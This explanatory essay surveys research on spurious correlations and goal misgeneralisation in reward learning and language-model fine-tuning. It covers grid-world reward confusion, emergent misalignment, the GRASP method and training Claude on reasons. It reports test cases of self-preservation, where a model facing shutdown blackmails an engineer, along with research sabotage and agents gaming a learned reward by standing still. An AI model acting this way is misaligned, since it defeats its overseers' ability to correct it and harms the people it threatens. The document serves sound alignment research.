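Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid worlds to study this. In three of them, the agent has to reach a goal square while carrying a glass of water. The water ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops, so still water predicts success in recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops.

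Suppose the reward model gives a points for finishing at the goal and b points for finishing with still water. If the better attempt in every pair has both and the worse attempt has neither, then

P(better over worse) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + b))).

The model's prediction of the person's choice depends only on the sum of a and b, so it predicts the same choice with 98% confidence whether a = 4 and b = 0 or a = 0 and b = 4. An agent trained on the reward with a = 0 and b = 4 can earn it by standing still anywhere.

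In the other three worlds, the goal had a usual position or colour in 90% of the training environments, but could have any in the test. Chen and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons of recorded attempts, then trained agents on the learned rewards. They did this five times for each world, and also tried a method that chooses its comparisons more carefully. The table gives the average true reward, with the standard deviation across the five runs:

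| Task | Standard method | Chosen comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reach the goal, with water | 12.90 ± 8.20 | 18.13 ± 2.15 |
| The same, with moving obstacles | 7.17 ± 6.56 | 11.78 ± 2.82 |
| The same, with lava to avoid | 8.70 ± 12.83 | 17.65 ± 1.97 |
| Goal usually in one place, with lava | 3.51 ± 1.26 | 7.21 ± 2.20 |
| Fetch a key that is usually yellow | 10.60 ± 2.85 | 11.52 ± 1.17 |
| Go to a door that is usually in the top wall | 1.58 ± 0.31 | 1.67 ± 0.53 |

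The wide variation in the standard method's scores matters more than their averages. According to Chen and colleagues, the scores depended mainly on how many of the five reward models had learned the wrong feature. Underspecification therefore affected the reward as well as the policy, and the random seed often determined which feature a reward model learned.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that irrelevant features, inconsistent preferences and a partial view of the situation can each make such errors worse. Agents trained on the mistaken rewards scored highly on the learned reward but poorly on the true one. Optimisation took them away from the kinds of behaviour the comparisons covered. As with imitation, the learner causes its own distribution shift, but here optimisation also pushes the agent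 towards behaviour that the reward model overrates.

Evidence about the reward models behind current language models is less direct. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used a reward model to select examples of good behaviour for training Claude, Anthropic's language model. These examples worked worse than ones chosen by a language model that had been told what to look for. The researchers think the reward model was poorly calibrated for situations of this kind. That suggests it didn't generalise to a new setting, but doesn't identify a correlate that it relied on.

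### Cases that separate the goals

The most direct remedy is to add training cases in which the intended cause and its correlate call for different behaviour, as moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels did. Something similar works for language models. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on insecure code made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to a spurious correlation. The examples all came from instructions to write as someone deliberately hiding faults, so every example combined insecure code with a malicious author. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as teaching material, the wider misalignment didn't appear.

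Deleting suspect training examples is less reliable than adding contrary ones. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied unwanted traits that models pick up from fine-tuning on another model's answers, including confusion about dates and a tendency to blackmail in a contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, dropping the prompts left both traits in place, but replacing the answers with a different model's removed them. Replacement may work better because it adds evidence against the unwanted behaviour as well as removing some of the evidence for it. Engels and Nanda still don't know which features of the data transmit the traits.

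Someone has to think of the separating cases, and a language model can help. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) described the maze with the mouse and the cheese to GPT-4 and showed it recordings of the agent. In 80% of their queries, GPT-4 pointed out that training couldn't distinguish the cheese from its location. The researchers then recorded the agent in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, had GPT-4 compare 1,800 pairs of attempts, and trained a reward model on its preferences. They used this reward model to continue training the agent in the original mazes.

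The agent then generalised better for seven of the tested sizes of the region where the cheese could appear. It did not improve when the region was a single square, even though the reward model had learned from mazes with the cheese elsewhere. The definition of ambiguity suggests that this is because both goals lead to the same behaviour when the agent's training mazes always have the cheese in the corner, so a reward that prefers cheese to corners can't affect the agent. A better reward helps only if the agent's training also includes cases where the two goals lead to different behaviour.

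Asking a person about ambiguous cases adds information more efficiently. De Haan and colleagues did this for imitation learning by querying an expert, and training models to disagree can identify pictures worth labelling. The method that Chen and colleagues tested picks the attempt whose rank would be most informative for the reward model, then finds its place in the ranking by asking a person to compare it with attempts already ranked. Each answer also gives information about other pairs, so ranking 20 attempts takes at most 69 questions but settles all 190 pairs.

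With the same number of questions, this method had the highest average in five of the six tasks. The statistical evidence is fairly weak because each task had only five runs. Chen and colleagues also warn that the method may be sensitive to mistakes in people's answers. A simpler method, which also chose informative questions but considered one pair at a time, did no better than the standard method in most tasks.

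A person can easily say whether a calm glass of water matters. But when the person can't tell which answer is right, the difficulty that Friedl and colleagues describe returns, because asking more questions gives the agent more evidence about what the person believes.

### Labelled environments

Invariance training requires a record of which environment each training case came from, but it doesn't require new cases or a suspect feature identified in advance. It assumes that a cause predicts its effect in the same way in every environment. In the coloured digits, shape was equally reliable in both training sets, but colour was more reliable in one than in the other.

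The method that Arjovsky and colleagues designed for this task looks for a network f that minimises

Σₑ [ Rₑ(f) + λ ( dRₑ(w·f)/dw at w = 1 )² ].

Here Rₑ is the average penalty in environment e, and w is a number that multiplies the network's output and so changes its confidence. The derivative is zero if the network's confidence is right for that environment. A network that uses colour should be 80% confident in one environment and 90% in the other, so no single confidence level suits both. A network that uses shape can be 75% confident in both and avoid the extra penalty, which is weighted by λ. For these digits, using shape alone gives a lower total penalty than using colour alone once λ is above about 20.

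Invariance training raised test accuracy from 17.1% to 66.9%, close to the highest accuracy possible from shape alone. It did much less well in controlled comparisons. Lopez-Paz had helped to invent the method, but *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that ordinary training did about as well on average as invariance training or any other method tested. The paper compared the methods on seven image data sets and tuned them all in the same way.

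λ is hard to choose, because engineers who judged a network by its accuracy on more data from the training environments would choose the one that uses colour. The environments also have to differ in how often colour agrees with the label. If it agreed 85% of the time in both, colour would look as invariant as shape, and the extra term would not discourage the network from using it. More generally, Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) point out in their survey *Causal Machine Learning* that the assumptions behind causal methods often cannot be tested with the data at hand.

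Even when invariance training works, it may only remove a bad feature. In the ice cream example, the link between shorts and purchases changed with the climate, so the training would discourage a network from using clothing, but it couldn't supply the missing weather data.

### Removing a direction during fine-tuning

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues propose a way to remove a spurious correlation without labels of any kind. Fine-tuning often keeps a model's original weight matrices and adds an update ΔW to each. Any such update is a sum of simple patterns uvᵀ, each of which detects one direction v in the layer's input and writes one direction u to its output. Their method, GRASP, has three steps:

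1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way.
2. Find the strongest pattern uvᵀ in each update.
3. Return to the original model and fine-tune it again, subtracting from every gradient g the part that lies along this pattern:

g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ.

The model keeps what it had already learned along that pattern but adds almost nothing to it. This is less disruptive than deleting the pattern, which may have legitimate uses.

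The strongest pattern is the spurious one only under certain assumptions. The unwanted trait has to push the weights in the same direction in every example, as a constant persona might. The task's push has to be spread over many directions and be much weaker than the trait's. If the trait's push is five times as strong as the task's, and the task's is spread evenly over 25 directions, the theorem guarantees that with enough data the alignment between the pattern found and the true one is at least 1 − 2/(5 × √25) = 0.92, where 1 is perfect.

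Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested the method on insecure code, bad medical advice, and financial advice from Reddit in which 70% of the documents leaned politically right:

| Training data | Unwanted effect | Ordinary fine-tuning | GRASP | Task score, ordinary | Task score, GRASP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insecure code | Misaligned answers elsewhere | 4.0% | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
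| Bad medical advice | Misaligned answers elsewhere | 2.7% | 0.5% | 2.28 out of 5 | 2.28 out of 5 |
| Financial advice | Right-leaning answers on other topics | 47.3% | 39.7% | 0.77 out of 5 | 0.99 out of 5 |

The first two task scores measure how well the model learned from the training data to write insecure code and give subtly bad advice. On political topics, the original model leaned right 33.6% of the time, so GRASP removed more than half of the drift. But the original model scored 1.69 for the content of its financial advice, so fine-tuning made the advice worse with or without GRASP.

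Gilligan-Lee and colleagues say that their theorem guarantees nothing if the correlation isn't spurious, which they consider an advantage. But their algorithm, GRASP, still removes the strongest pattern, even if that pattern isn't spurious. If the task were simple and uniform, the strongest pattern could be the task itself. They suggest that people inspect the pattern and judge whether to remove it. GRASP thus adds an assumption about what spurious correlations look like, and it still needs a person who knows what the developers intended.

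### Training on reasons

Examples show a model what to do, while explanations can also identify which feature of the situation matters. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, the rewards could not determine whether agents chose objects by colour, shape or texture, but explanations did. Kutasov and colleagues tried a similar approach with Claude's values.

Researchers were trying to fix misbehaviour by Claude 4 models in fictional dilemmas where the model acts by itself, using software tools. In one, a model that is about to be shut down can blackmail an engineer to prevent it. Nearly all of the models' safety training had consisted of chats without tools, so it didn't specify whether they should behave well everywhere or only in chats. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 was also considerably more likely to sabotage research when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

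The researchers trained Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over three kinds of dilemma:

| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more reasoning about values | about 30 million | about 3% |
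| A larger set of these | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on examples of the assistant behaving well in dilemmas similar to those in the test made little difference on its own. Adding reasoning to the examples helped much more. Training on advice, where the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only discusses it, worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about dilemmas like those in the test. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader assessment of its behaviour.

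The advice format was not enough by itself. Before training, a language model had rewritten each answer to fit the principles in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a detailed account of Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour. Without this rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, hardly lower than with no further training. The rewriting may have improved more than the reasons given in the answers, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why their methods work.

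Training models on documents about the constitution and on stories of AI systems behaving well also reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at preventing harm. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that teaching models the content of their specification improves how they generalise from later alignment training.

OpenAI's researchers had less success with a similar approach. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, training on documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. In more realistic chat and agent tests, models trained on documents about aligned AI scored about the same as those trained on documents about misaligned AI. The two companies used different models, documents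 and later training, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they show that this kind of training doesn't always help.

Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, is more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written seven months after Kutasov and colleagues published their results, he said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He was judging alignment training in general, and his view fits part of the earlier evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing after training on dilemmas like those in the test, but in very different situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training used the newer methods.

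Results are better for failures that researchers can already measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten such failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on larger models. But a benchmark for deception already contains much information about what the developers want, and nobody can build one for a failure they haven't thought of.

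Reasons don't remove the ambiguity that Friedl and colleagues describe, either. A model that holds the values in the constitution and a model that predicts what the constitution's writers would approve of could give the same advice. Tests by Kutasov and colleagues go further because they measure what the model does in a dilemma as well as what it says, but they cover only a few kinds of dilemma. They also found that models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. This difference remained in Claude Opus 4.5, which never blackmailed anyone in their tests.
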